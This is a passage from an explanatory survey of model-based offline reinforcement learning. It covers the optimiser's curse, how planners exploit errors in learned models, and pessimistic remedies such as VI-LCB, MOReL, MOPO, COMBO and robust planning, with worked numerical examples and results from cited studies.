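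Searching over all policies takes a lot of computation, so the algorithm instead trains a critic, a network that scores how far the simulated next states are from real ones. It then defines a new decision problem that keeps the environment's true dynamics but uses the model's error at each step as the reward. A policy that does well in this problem finds the model's mistakes. If values are smooth, the highest return any policy can achieve in this problem, multiplied by γL, bounds the gap for every policy. The algorithm uses such a policy to collect more data where the model is weak, then refits the model. In a demonstration with strong wind in a narrow opening in a wall, the random initial data hardly covered the windy area, and the algorithm directed its next samples there.

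In five simulated control tasks, the starting data under-represented sensitive regions such as ground contact and joint limits. Compared with a model fitted to those data alone, the new method reduced prediction error there by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. On the pendulum, error in the sensitive regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but overall error rose from 0.055 to 0.076. In a further test on four tasks, policies trained only in the new method's simulators came close to optimal in the real task. Policies trained in simulators fitted by maximum likelihood to data from an ordinary reward-seeking learner failed in three of the four.

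These comparisons change both the data and the loss, so they don't show how much the loss contributed. The simulators in the policy test also came from a million steps of interaction with the real task, which an offline learner does not have. An offline learner could still use the objective and give more weight to the recorded transitions that matter most to the policies under consideration. But weighting cannot make up for missing records. For example, no weighting of the batch from the controller that always set a = −0.5s can identify the effect of the action.

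## Why optimising against the model favours its mistakes

A model that is right on average about every action can still mislead a planner, because the planner chooses the action with the highest estimate, and that estimate is more likely than the others to be too high. Errors that would cancel in an average over the batch therefore become an upward bias when the planner takes the maximum.

### Ten equal actions

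Suppose a learner must choose once among ten actions. Each succeeds with probability 0.5, and the batch contains four tries of each. The learner estimates each action's value by its share of successes. These estimates are unbiased, meaning that each averages 0.5 over many batches.

A given action succeeds four times out of four with probability 1/16, so the chance that none of the ten does is (15/16)¹⁰, or 0.524. In 47.6% of batches, then, at least one action has a perfect record. In another 50.1% the best record is three out of four, and in the remaining 2.4% it is two or fewer. The highest estimate averages

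0.476 × 1 + 0.501 × 0.75 + 0.024 × 0.5 ≈ 0.86

The action with the highest estimate still succeeds only half the time. With a hundred actions instead of ten, the highest estimate averages 0.9996. More data reduce the overestimate, but slowly. With ten actions, the highest estimate averages about 0.62 after 40 tries of each action and 0.54 after 400.

So far the learner gets less reward than it predicted, but it could not have chosen better, because all ten actions are equally good. Suppose an eleventh action succeeds with probability 0.7 and occurs so often in the batch that its estimate is also 0.7. The learner will choose it only if none of the other ten has succeeded three times or more, which happens in 2.4% of batches. In the rest, it picks an action worth 0.5. The best action loses because thousands of records have made its estimate accurate, while at least one of the other estimates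 is higher by chance. Collecting more records of the best action would not help.

### The optimiser's curse

The same thing happens with any unbiased estimates. Let Q̂(a) be the estimate for action a, and let a* be the action that is truly best. In every batch, the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for a*. Averaging over batches gives

E[max Q̂(a)] ≥ E[Q̂(a*)] = Q(a*) = max Q(a)

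The inequality is strict if some other action sometimes has a higher estimate than a*. If â is the action that the learner chooses, its expected disappointment has two parts, neither of which can be negative:

E[Q̂(â) − Q(â)] = (E[Q̂(â)] − Q(a*)) + (Q(a*) − E[Q(â)])

The first bracket is how much the learner overestimates the best achievable reward. The second is the reward it loses by not choosing the best action. With ten equal actions, the brackets are 0.36 and 0. Adding the eleventh action changes them to about 0.17 and 0.20, so the total disappointment is almost the same, but more than half of it is now lost reward.

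Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They wrote for decision analysts, who estimate the value of several projects and recommend the best, and suggested that the effect may be one reason executives distrust such analyses. In their simplest example, three options are all worth 0 and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average.

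One might expect the curse to fade quickly when the options really differ. It fades more slowly than the original paper indicated. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after a consultant, Tim Nieman, drew their attention to an error in their simulation:

| Gap between true values | Chance of choosing the best | Disappointment, as first printed | Disappointment, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
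| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

When the gap is one standard deviation, the analyst picks the best option nearly three times in four, but still overestimates the chosen option's value by about half a standard deviation on average.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The analyst starts from a prior belief about how good the options are likely to be and moves each estimate towards it, moving it further when the evidence is weaker. If the prior is correct, the estimate of the chosen option is right on average, even after the choice. Suppose the learner with eleven actions begins as if it had already seen ten successes and ten failures of each. An action with a perfect record of four then has an estimate of 14/24, or 0.58, while the well-tried action stays at 0.7 and is chosen. A weak prior of one success and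 one failure would not have been enough here, because the lucky action's estimate would still be 5/6, or 0.83.

This correction often doesn't change which option is chosen. If every option has the same prior and equally precise evidence, the correction moves all the estimates towards the prior by the same proportion, so the option with the highest raw estimate is still the best choice given the data. A planner loses reward mainly when the evidence is much less precise for some options than for others, which is usually the case when a different policy collected the dataset.

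### Estimated decision processes

In a decision process, the learner estimates transition probabilities and computes values from them, which adds a second source of bias. Values are not linear in the probabilities, so unbiased probability estimates can give biased values even when the learner makes no choice. For example, a machine that gives a reward of 1 at each step and keeps running with probability 0.5 has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.5), or 1.82, at γ = 0.9. If the learner estimates the probability from four records, the estimated values range from 1, when the machine stopped every time, to 10, when it never stopped, and average 2.46.

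Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, derived formulas for this bias and for the variance of the estimates, and tested them on the records of a mail-order clothing company. Every two to three weeks, the company had to choose which customers to send a catalogue. The researchers sorted its 1.72 million customers into 64 states by how recently they had bought, how often, and how much they had spent. They then split the customers into 250 groups, estimated a model from each, and used it to compute the value of the company's existing mailing policy. These estimates averaged $28.65, compared with $28.54 from all the data together. The estimates from individual groups varied much more, with a standard deviation of $0.97, even though each group had about 657,000 observations.

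Those figures concern a policy the company had fixed in advance. Mannor and colleagues warn that their formulas no longer apply once the learner picks the policy by optimising against the estimates, because optimisation tends to favour actions whose values are overestimated. They illustrate this with two actions, both worth 0, each with n noisy observations. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the higher of the two averages exceeds 0 by about 0.56/√n in expectation.

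Mannor and colleagues suggest dividing the data, choosing the policy on one half and estimating its value on the other. In the ten-action example, four fresh tries of the chosen action would give an estimate that averages 0.5. Splitting the data removes the bias from the reported value if the errors in the two halves are independent, which they are not when both halves share a wrong assumption about the form of the model. It does not improve the policy. They offer no solution to that problem and doubt that a general one exists, since the records lack the information needed to choose better.

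### Steering towards the errors

Planning over more steps gives errors more chances to add up in the same direction. For example, suppose a learner earns a reward only if it gets through five rooms in a row, each with ten doors. Every door opens with probability 0.5, and the dataset contains four tries of each. In each room, the learner picks the door that opened most often in the dataset. Its estimated chance of success averages 0.86⁵, or 0.48, while the true chance is 0.03. Value iteration has the same weakness because it takes a maximum in every state and passes the result back to the states before it.

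The number of possible plans also grows quickly with their length. If the errors in the estimated values of m plans are normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the largest error is on average at most σ√(2 ln m). For ten plans this bound is 2.1σ. With ten actions to choose from at each of ten steps, there are ten billion plans, and the bound rises to 6.8σ. The actual figure is smaller because plans that share steps share errors, but a more thorough search still finds plans with larger errors in their favour.

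A planner can also choose which states and actions it visits. The simulation lemma weights each of the model's errors by how often the policy visits that state and action. A fixed policy's visits don't depend on the errors, but a planner's do, because it uses the model to choose them. Suppose a trip takes 30 minutes on dry roads and 40 on icy ones, but the model has seen few icy roads and predicts 25 minutes for them. The planner will send every trip over the ice, even though icy roads made up only 1% of the batch. If the model had instead predicted 55 minutes, an error of the same size, the planner would have stayed on dry roads and the error would not have lengthened the trip.

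Researchers call it model exploitation when a planner chooses actions that score well only because the model is wrong about them. The errors can come from extrapolation as well as from chance in a small sample. A neural network gives a prediction for any state and action, however far from the data, and nothing guarantees that its errors there are small or centred on zero. An actor-critic can reach regions far from the data through many small updates, each of which raises the simulated reward.

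An online learner would make the trip once and use the result to correct the model, as in the earlier example of the faulty sensor. The batch learner never receives a record of that trip, so it cannot make the same correction.

### A robot that walked only in the model

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) observed this in *Offline Robotic World Model* with ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. They fitted a recurrent neural network to recordings, at 50 time steps per second, of an expert policy walking at commanded speeds. The network reads the last 32 steps and predicts the next state through five separate output layers, whose disagreement they used as a measure of uncertainty. They then trained new policies inside the model, with 4,096 simulated robots each taking 100 steps between updates. They subtracted λ times the disagreement from the reward at every step and repeated the training with different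 values of λ.

With λ at 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards in the model but failed when Li and colleagues tested them on what they call the real dynamics. The robot collided with things, lost its footing or did not walk at all. With λ = 1, the simulated reward rose steadily and the policy also worked in the test. At 2 and above, the robot stood still or made small, useless movements. Li and colleagues plot the rewards without giving values, and do not say whether this test used the physical robot. In the same work, they also ran a policy trained on offline data on the physical robot.

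The simulated reward was high for the policies that failed, so using it to choose λ would have led to a bad choice. In a wider comparison in simulation, methods with no penalty for uncertainty could move a robot arm to a target if the data covered the task well enough, but in walking tasks they led to collisions and falls.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026), an independent audit, measures the same kind of failure and suggests some possible causes. Singh rebuilt the robot's model from the released code and trained it on the released recording, 200 seconds of simulated trotting on flat ground. Singh then trained policies inside several versions of the model and tested them in a separate physics simulation. A policy from the originally released model reached a return of 2.07 inside the model and fell in 10% of test episodes. Policies from three rebuilt models reached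 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, and fell in every episode. Part of the difference in return may come from the penalty for disagreement between networks, which a single network cannot incur, but the rebuilt models clearly failed to predict that their policies would fall.

The cause lay largely in the recording, which contains no falls in its 10,000 rows. As a result, the rebuilt models almost never predicted falls. Policies that fell in all 80 episodes of the physics test fell in at most 0.2% of simulated episodes. The simulated states and commands of the failed policies were also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recording as those of the expert policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy from the released model.

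Singh also ran the expert policy, without further training, in 97 versions of the model. Less accurate versions tended to predict lower returns for this policy, with a rank correlation of −0.86 between model error and predicted return. Model error thus tended to lower the predicted return of a policy that had not been optimised against the model, whereas the inflated returns appeared when a policy could adapt to the errors.

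Penalising uncertainty did not reliably stop policies from exploiting the model's errors. Singh rebuilt the model with five output layers and trained two policies in it with the penalty. One stood still and the other fell every time. In another model, trained on six million steps from the physics simulation, simulated episodes shrank from 228 steps to one during training. The penalty outweighed any reward the robot could get by walking, so the policy learned to end each episode immediately. Singh attributes some of the problems with the models trained on these data to two design mistakes, poor scaling of the states and too little training.

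λ is hard to set because the measure of uncertainty is flawed. In the released model, disagreement ranks the errors well, with a correlation of 0.90 after 100 steps, but it is far too small. To cover 68% of errors, it would have to be 6.6 times as large one step ahead and 31 times as large after 100 steps. A single value of λ can correct for a constant factor but not for one that grows along the rollout.

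Improving the model's predictions did not reliably prevent failure either. Singh fine-tuned the released model on the new physics data and tested 18 of the resulting copies. All 18 predicted recordings of the expert walking more accurately than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed. This fits the general argument, since those recordings measure error in the states the expert visits, and a new policy can visit others. The evidence is limited to one gait of one robot, in a physics simulation that Singh built by hand, with short training on a laptop. The expert policy did walk in that simulation, however, falling in one of 80 episodes.

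### Hallucination and thin data

If planners exploit a model where it had little training data, it would help to identify those places in advance. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied this for models that generate video. They use "hallucination" for a simulated future that looks plausible but departs from what the environment would do. They assembled 65,600 trajectories, or 427 hours of video, from 210 simulated control tasks and games, with actions and rewards recorded. They trained a 350-million-parameter world model, based on Dreamer 4's design, on 200 of the tasks and kept the other ten for testing.

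They found three kinds of failure. In the first, the encoder misrepresents the scene before any prediction begins. Shown an unfamiliar maze, it may place the player and the goal correctly but draw the walls of a maze from the training data. In the second, the model predicts much the same future whatever the player does, so a planner has no basis for choosing between actions. In the third, a rollout drifts into impossible events, such as a ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

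Hansen and Wang then tested three predictors of error that need no access to the true outcome:

- They decode a predicted frame into an image, encode it again and measure how far the result has moved.
- They measure how much the prediction changes during the last refinement steps that produce each frame.
- They repeat the prediction with different random seeds and measure the spread.

Fast-moving scenes raise all three measures, so the researchers divide each by the usual amount of motion. On 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each predictor had an absolute rank correlation of about 0.80 with rollout quality. This is strong evidence that the predictors track rollout quality on sequences like the recorded ones. But a planner selects its own sequences, and the researchers did not test whether the correlation holds for those.

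One remedy uses only the existing data. The 20 tasks with the longest recordings supplied 26% of all frames and the 20 with the shortest only 0.7%, so Hansen and Wang sampled each task equally often instead of each frame. They did this for the encoder alone in one run and for the whole model in another, with equal amounts of extra training. Rollout quality improved by 0.42 decibels in the encoder-only run and by 0.88 in the whole-model run. The model's sensitivity to actions hardly changed in the encoder-only run but rose clearly in the whole-model run.

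For the ten unseen tasks they collected new data, 50 trajectories per task. In one version, a planner searched the world model for action sequences with high predicted error and carried them out in the environment. This deliberately sends the planner towards the model's weak points, where the environment can correct them. They compared the result with other ways of collecting the same amount of data:

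| Source of the new data | Image quality of rollouts (dB) | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| No new data | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Doing nothing | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Seeking predicted error | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |

The image column compares the rollout with repeating the last frame. The task score runs from 0 to 1 and comes from planning in the model. Acting at random scores 0.118. Searching for errors without an expert gave about 90% of the score obtained with expert data.

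In the rows for inaction and random actions, the new data improved the images by more than 13 decibels, but the planner did worse than it did with no new data. One likely reason is that random actions seldom reach the states that a good plan passes through, so the model improved in places that mattered little for planning. With only three episodes per task, the exact scores are uncertain.

Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is mainly a problem of coverage, and the gains from resampling and targeted collection support this conclusion. They studied one model size in simulated tasks and leave open whether the result holds for larger models or real robots. The larger problem for a batch learner is that targeted collection, the stronger remedy, requires a live environment.

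### When certainty equivalence is enough

Plain certainty equivalence still does well in the two settings from the opening section, evenly sampled tables and linear-quadratic control, but only under precise conditions.

For tables, Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, give the learner N independent samples of every state-action pair. With high probability, the resulting policy is within ε of the best if N is at least of order

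1/((1−γ)³ε²)

up to a logarithmic factor. The result assumes known rewards and an ε of at most 1/√(1−γ), and any planner will do if it solves the estimated process accurately enough.

At γ = 0.9, values can reach 10, and finding a policy whose value is within 1 of the best takes on the order of 1,000 samples of every state-action pair. At γ = 0.99, values can reach 100, and getting within 10 of the best takes about 10,000 samples of every pair. The planner still takes a maximum over noisy estimates, but every pair is well sampled, so none can be chosen because a few lucky samples inflated its estimate, as in the example with eleven actions. With 1,000 pairs, sampling each one 1,000 times takes a million records. If the behaviour policy produced the rarest pair only once in 100,000 records, the batch would need 100 million records to include that pair 1,000 times.

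Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) prove in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that, for linear-quadratic control, the extra cost caused by model error shrinks with the square of that error, whether the controller observes the full state or only partial, noisy measurements. In a one-step example, let the cost of an action u be (1 + 2u)² + u², where the first term is the squared remaining distance from a target and the second is a penalty for effort. The best action is −0.4, at a cost of 0.2. A learner that estimates the action's effect as 2.2 instead of 2 chooses −0.377 and incurs a cost 1.4% above the minimum. With an estimate of 2.1, the cost is 0.35% above the minimum, so halving the error cuts the extra cost to about a quarter.

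The learner's forecast is much worse than its decision. With the estimate of 2.2, it predicts a cost of 0.171, but the actual cost is 0.203. A planner can therefore predict its performance badly and still act almost optimally, as long as a small error in the model changes its choice only slightly. In the examples with doors and icy roads, a small error could instead make the planner choose an entirely different option.

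The theorem requires the true system to be linear and possible to stabilise, and the estimates to be close enough to it already. Under these conditions, a linear model also has no regions far from the data where it can go wrong, because the same few coefficients describe every state and all the records help to estimate them. The records must still vary enough to determine the coefficients, and those from the controller that always set a = −0.5s did not.

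## Restraining the planner where the data are thin

A fixed dataset usually covers some actions well and others hardly at all. The standard remedy is pessimism, which lowers the estimated value of poorly covered states and actions so that the planner gains less from the model's errors there. This requires a measure of how wrong the model might be, which the learner cannot get by comparing the model with the environment.

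### A lower bound on the true value

Suppose that one action succeeded in 700 of 1,000 recorded tries and another in all four of its tries. Certainty equivalence picks the rarely tried action, because its estimate is 1 and the other's is 0.7. A pessimistic learner first subtracts a width that shrinks with the number of tries, n:

width = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the reduced estimate exceeds the true success rate with probability at most δ. For δ = 0.05, the width is 1.22/√n.

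| Action | Tries | Estimate | Width | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well tried | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| Rarely tried | 4 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

The penalty reverses the choice. Even with a perfect record, the rarely tried action would need 14 tries to be chosen. Subtracting the same amount from both estimates would not have changed the choice, so pessimism affects the policy only where some actions have more data than others. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction can also reverse the choice, but it requires a prior belief about how good actions tend to be. The lower bound can be computed without one, but it is designed to be too low.

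Online learners often use the same widths for the opposite purpose. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) explains that an online learner may favour a rarely tried action because trying it brings in data, whereas an offline learner uses the width to rule the action out.

The same reasoning extends from single actions to whole policies. Let L(π) be a lower bound on the true value J(π) of every policy π, let π̂ be the policy with the highest bound, and let π* be the best policy. Then

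J(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π*)

so choosing π̂ costs at most J(π*) − L(π*). That difference depends only on how tight the bound is for the best policy. If the batch covers other policies badly, their bounds are loose, and a loose lower bound only makes the planner less likely to choose them. It is therefore enough for the batch to cover one good policy.

Without pessimism, the planner maximises the model's estimate Ĵ, and the corresponding bound is

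J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)) + (Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂))

The last bracketed term is the overestimate for the policy the planner selects. Nobody knows in advance which policy this will be, so the batch has to cover every policy the planner might select.

In the earlier driving example, a good policy stays on dry roads, which make up 99% of the records, so its coverage ratio can be as low as 1/0.99, or about 1.01. A planner using certainty equivalence still routes every trip over the ice, because the model wrongly predicts that this is five minutes faster. Any penalty of more than five minutes on icy roads prevents this, even though the model's error there is 15 minutes. The penalised estimate is a true lower bound only if the penalty is at least 15 minutes.

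### Subtracting a width at every step

For problems small enough to tabulate, Li and colleagues analyse VI-LCB, which stands for value iteration with lower confidence bounds. It starts with every Q-value at 0 and repeats the update

Q(s, a) ← max{R(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′) − w(s, a), 0}

This is ordinary value iteration with a width w subtracted each time. Apart from a very small added term, w(s, a) is the larger of

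√(cℓ · Var / n) and 2cℓ / ((1−γ)n)

with a cap at 1/(1−γ). Here n is the number of records of the pair, Var is the variance of the estimated value of the next state, c is a constant, and ℓ is a logarithm that grows slowly with the size of the batch. Because the update uses the already reduced values of later states, doubt about a later step also lowers the value of the steps that lead to it.

The width includes the variance for the same reason that the simulation lemma weights errors by value, so it can be small if all the likely next states have similar values. A state-action pair with no records gets the largest possible width and so a value of 0, the lowest possible when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

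Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the resulting policy is within ε of the best if the number of records is at least of order

S·C / ((1−γ)³ε²)

up to a logarithmic factor. S is the number of states, and C is the coverage ratio from before, computed for the best policy alone. They also prove that no method can manage with fewer records in general, apart from constants and logarithms. An earlier analysis of VI-LCB had (1−γ)⁵ in place of (1−γ)³, which at γ = 0.9 means 100 times as many records. Half of the improvement, a factor of ten, came from reusing all the records in every sweep, and the other half from basing the width on the variance.

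With 1,000 states, γ = 0.9, C = 2 and ε = 1, the formula gives two million records. If there are ten actions, the transition table has ten million entries, so the batch is too small to estimate most of them reliably. The learner can still find a good policy because it needs accurate estimates only for the states and actions that policy visits.

The number of actions enters only through C in this formula. Li and colleagues also give a refined C, which caps the best policy's share of visits to any state-action pair at 1/S. When the batch covers every pair evenly, the refined C equals the number of actions, and the total matches the result of Agarwal, Kakade and Yang for evenly sampled tables.

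The theorem describes how the data requirement scales but is of little use for estimating the size of a practical batch. The proof uses c = 144. With a million records, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the algorithm then sets the value of every pair with fewer than about 5,500 records to 0. The researchers set the constant to 0.05 in their experiment, which uses a version for tasks of fixed length, although the proof for that version requires 16.

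In the experiment, a gambler with up to 50 dollars bets on a coin that comes up heads 45% of the time. VI-LCB lost less reward than plain value iteration at every sample size from 54 to 22,026, and its loss shrank almost exactly as one over the square root of the sample size, as the theory predicts. The samples were spread at random over all possible bets, so the experiment mostly tests the effect of small samples and hardly tests the case where the batch leaves out good actions.

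A learner can run VI-LCB without knowing C, but it can't find out C from the batch, so it can't tell whether the batch is large enough. Li and colleagues show this with a choice between two actions. The familiar action leads to a reward half the time, while the other has an unknown chance of success and appears on average once in K trajectories. C is close to 1 if the unfamiliar action is worse, and K if it is better. About 37% of batches with K trajectories don't contain the unfamiliar action, and from those the learner can't tell the two cases apart.

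### Penalising a learned model

A robot with continuous joint angles is almost never in exactly the same state twice, so counting the records for each state does not show where the data are thin. Two methods from 2020 use an ensemble of neural networks instead.

Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, in *MOReL*, divide state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the learner can guarantee that the model's error there is at most some level α. Taking an unknown action leads in simulation to an extra state called HALT, which the policy can never leave and which pays −κ at every step. Since nobody can measure the true error, the practical version uses disagreement between the networks' predictions fᵢ:

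disagreement(s, a) = max over i and j of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖

If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the pair counts as unknown.

The guarantee depends on when the best policy first reaches an unknown pair. Suppose that rewards lie between −1 and 1, κ = 1, the model is exact on known pairs, and the planner solves the penalised problem perfectly. If the best policy first takes an unknown action at step T, the learned policy falls short of it by at most

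(2/(1−γ)) × γᵀ

or the average of this if T varies. At γ = 0.9, where values run from −10 to 10, the bound is 11.8 for T = 5, 2.4 for T = 20 and 0.1 for T = 50. More data of the same kind cannot remove this loss if the behaviour policy never takes those actions.

Kidambi and colleagues show that some such loss is unavoidable for any offline method. If the best policy spends a share ε of its discounted time in unknown pairs, their method loses at most 2ε/(1−γ)². They also construct an environment in which every offline learner's loss matches this bound up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. The two bounds therefore grow in nearly the same way, but they leave the size of the loss fairly uncertain. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the upper bound is 20 and the lower bound is 0.54, on a scale from −100 to 100.

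Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the threshold with a gradual penalty. They start from the exact identity behind the simulation lemma with the true environment and the model exchanged:

Ĵ − J = γ/(1−γ) × average of (P̂ − P)V over the policy's simulated visits

This form is convenient because the learner can generate the simulated visits itself. The true value function V remains unknown, but with rewards between 0 and 1 it never exceeds 1/(1−γ). If u(s, a) is at least as large as the L1 error of the model at (s, a), then planning in the model with the reward

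r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a), where λ = γ/(2(1−γ))

gives every policy a value no higher than its true one.

The theoretical λ is large, at 4.5 for γ = 0.9 and 49.5 for γ = 0.99. In the second case, an L1 error of about 0.02 cancels the largest possible reward. A smaller λ is enough if values change smoothly with the state and u bounds the distance between predicted and true next states, but Yu and colleagues note that this smoothness is generally impossible to verify.

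Let U(π) be the discounted sum of u along the simulated rollouts of a policy π. The learned policy π̂ then satisfies, for every π,

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λU(π)

The factor of 2 arises because the model may undervalue π by as much as λU(π), and the penalty then subtracts λU(π) again. When π is the behaviour policy, the model is usually accurate on the states it visits, so the learned policy should do at least nearly as well. It can also do much better if some better policy stays where u is small.

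A gradual penalty lets a policy pass through an uncertain region to reach a good one. With γ = 0.9, suppose a policy can either receive a reward of 0.5 forever, which is worth 5, or take one uncertain step that gives no reward but leads to a reward of 1 forever. With a penalty of 2 on the uncertain step, the second option is worth −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7, so the planner chooses it. If MOReL's threshold marks that step as unknown, the step leads to HALT in the planning model, which with κ = 1 makes the option worth −9, so the planner avoids it. Avoiding the step helps if the model is wrong about where it leads.

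In practice, MOPO departs from its theory and sets u to the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts. Yu and colleagues say that this measure has no guarantee and treat λ as a setting to tune. The measure also includes randomness in the environment, so MOPO penalizes random outcomes even when the model predicts their probabilities correctly. The standard test environments hide this problem because they are deterministic, so any spread the networks predict there reflects a poor fit.

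### Lowering values on simulated data

A third method avoids measuring uncertainty at all. Yu, Kumar and colleagues, in *COMBO*, argue that uncertainty estimates from large networks are unreliable, and change how the critic learns instead. They adapt conservative Q-learning (CQL), a model-free method that lowers the Q-values of actions missing from the data. COMBO's critic minimises

β(average Q on simulated pairs − average Q on recorded pairs) + ½ × average of (Q − target)²

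where the target is the usual r + γQ(s′, a′), and the squared error covers a mixture of simulated and recorded steps. The first term lowers Q-values on rollouts and raises them on the batch.

In a table, the size of this effect is easy to calculate. Let ρ be a pair's share of the simulated data and d its share of the batch, and suppose that the mixture is half and half, with the current policy producing the rollouts. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

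Q = target − 2β(ρ − d)/(ρ + d)

The adjustment lowers the value of a state-action pair by 2β if the pair appears only in simulation, and by 1.6β if it makes up 9% of the rollouts and 1% of the batch. It doesn't change the value of a pair that is equally common in both. Pairs that are more common in the batch than in the rollouts gain value, but the average adjustment over the policy's simulated visits is never positive.

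This calculation also shows that COMBO's penalty depends on how unusual a state-action pair is, regardless of how well the model predicts it. COMBO penalizes a walking robot's unfamiliar stride equally whether the model simulates it perfectly or gets it badly wrong. Yu and colleagues prove that the method still gives a lower bound on value without an estimate of the model's error, but they have to choose β, which plays much the same role as λ.

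### Planning against many models

Robust planning considers all the models that fit the data reasonably well and prepares for the worst of them:

max over policies π of the min over models P̂ of Ĵ(π)

If the set of models includes the true environment, the inner minimum is a lower bound on the policy's true value. RAMBO, which Marc Rigter and co-workers introduced in 2022, trains two networks against each other. The policy learns to earn more reward in the model, while the model learns to reduce that reward and still fit the recorded transitions. Thousands of records from dry roads keep the model close to the truth there, but it can predict much longer trips on ice because there are few records to fit. The penalty therefore appears only where the records are too sparse to constrain the model, and the learner has to decide how much worse the model may fit them.

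The worst model in a set may be very unlikely, so Guo, Shao and Geng (2022), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*, keep a probability distribution over models instead. The distribution can be a Bayesian posterior, which combines prior knowledge with the batch, or equal weights on the members of an ensemble. At each step they draw N models from it, compute the policy's expected value under each, and continue with the model that gives the k-th lowest value.

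Suppose three equally likely models put the value of the next state at 10, 8 and 2. Their average is 6.67, and robust planning uses the lowest value, 2. If the learner draws two models with replacement and keeps the lower value, it gets 10 one time in nine, 8 three times in nine and 2 five times in nine, for an average of 4.89. More generally, the learner can draw N models and keep the kth-lowest value. A larger N makes the estimate more pessimistic, and a larger k makes it less so. With N = k = 1, the estimate averages 6.67, with no pessimism.

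Using a distribution over models avoids a weakness of reward penalties. The models may predict different landing places for a robot's foot even though all of them are equally good. MOReL and MOPO can penalise such a step, which is why Guo and colleagues consider them over-conservative. With a distribution over models, every model drawn gives the step the same value, so it is not penalised. Some later Bayesian methods drop the bias towards bad outcomes so that they can use long rollouts.

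### Does the penalty find the errors?

The MOPO experiments include a direct test of how much the penalty matters. In two of the tasks, a simulated two-legged runner called the half-cheetah and a two-legged walker had to run, and the data came from policies learning to do the same. In the other two, the data came from robots running forwards, but the new reward asked the half-cheetah to jump and a four-legged "ant" to run at an angle of 30 degrees. Yu and colleagues compared MOPO's usual penalty with disagreement between the networks, with no penalty, and with the model's true error, which they could obtain from the physics simulator in two of the tasks:

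| Task | Predicted deviation | Disagreement | No penalty | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, running | 6,406 | 6,449 | 6,409 | 6,984 |
| Walker | 1,916 | 1,924 | 1,421 | – |
| Half-cheetah, jumping | 4,017 | 3,577 | −981 | 3,819 |
| Ant at an angle | 2,531 | 2,256 | 19 | – |

The penalty did not change the average return of the running half-cheetah, but it made the results more consistent. In the two tasks with a new goal, removing the penalty sharply reduced the return. In the jumping task, the standard deviation of the return over six training runs without a penalty was 5,625, so some runs probably went well and others failed completely. Using the true error instead of an estimate improved the running return by only 9% and did not help with jumping, which suggests that poor uncertainty estimates were not the main limit on these tasks.

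Even with its pessimism, MOPO learned policies that outperformed the best episodes in the batch, which scored 1,809 for jumping and 2,312 for running at an angle. The ant could also learn to run at 45 degrees, almost matching the best recorded episode, but it could not learn to run at 60 or 90 degrees.

A year later, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared six penalties from the literature. Among them is the standard deviation of the ensemble as a whole, which combines the randomness that each network predicts with the disagreement between them:

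variance = average of (σᵢ² + μᵢ²) − (average of μᵢ)²

If two networks predict 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the variance of their equally weighted mixture is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and its square root is 1.12. MOPO's penalty is 0.5 and MOReL's measure is 2. If the networks agreed, MOPO's penalty would stay the same and MOReL's measure would fall to 0.

The researchers used two tests to measure how well each penalty ranks the model's real errors. In the transfer test, they trained the model on one dataset and tested it on data from other policies. In the exploitation test, they trained policies in the model without a penalty, kept those whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed their simulated steps in the physics simulator. The hopper in the table is a one-legged robot.

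| Penalty | Half-cheetah, transfer | Half-cheetah, exploitation | Hopper, transfer | Hopper, exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Variance of log-likelihood | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
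| Divergence of one network from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation ranked the errors best or equal best in every column, but its lead over the penalties of MOPO and MOReL is small. More importantly, on the half-cheetah every useful penalty tracked errors clearly worse on exploitative policies than on recorded data. Exploitative policies are the ones a penalty is needed for, so a good correlation on recorded data can overstate how well a penalty will restrain a planner.

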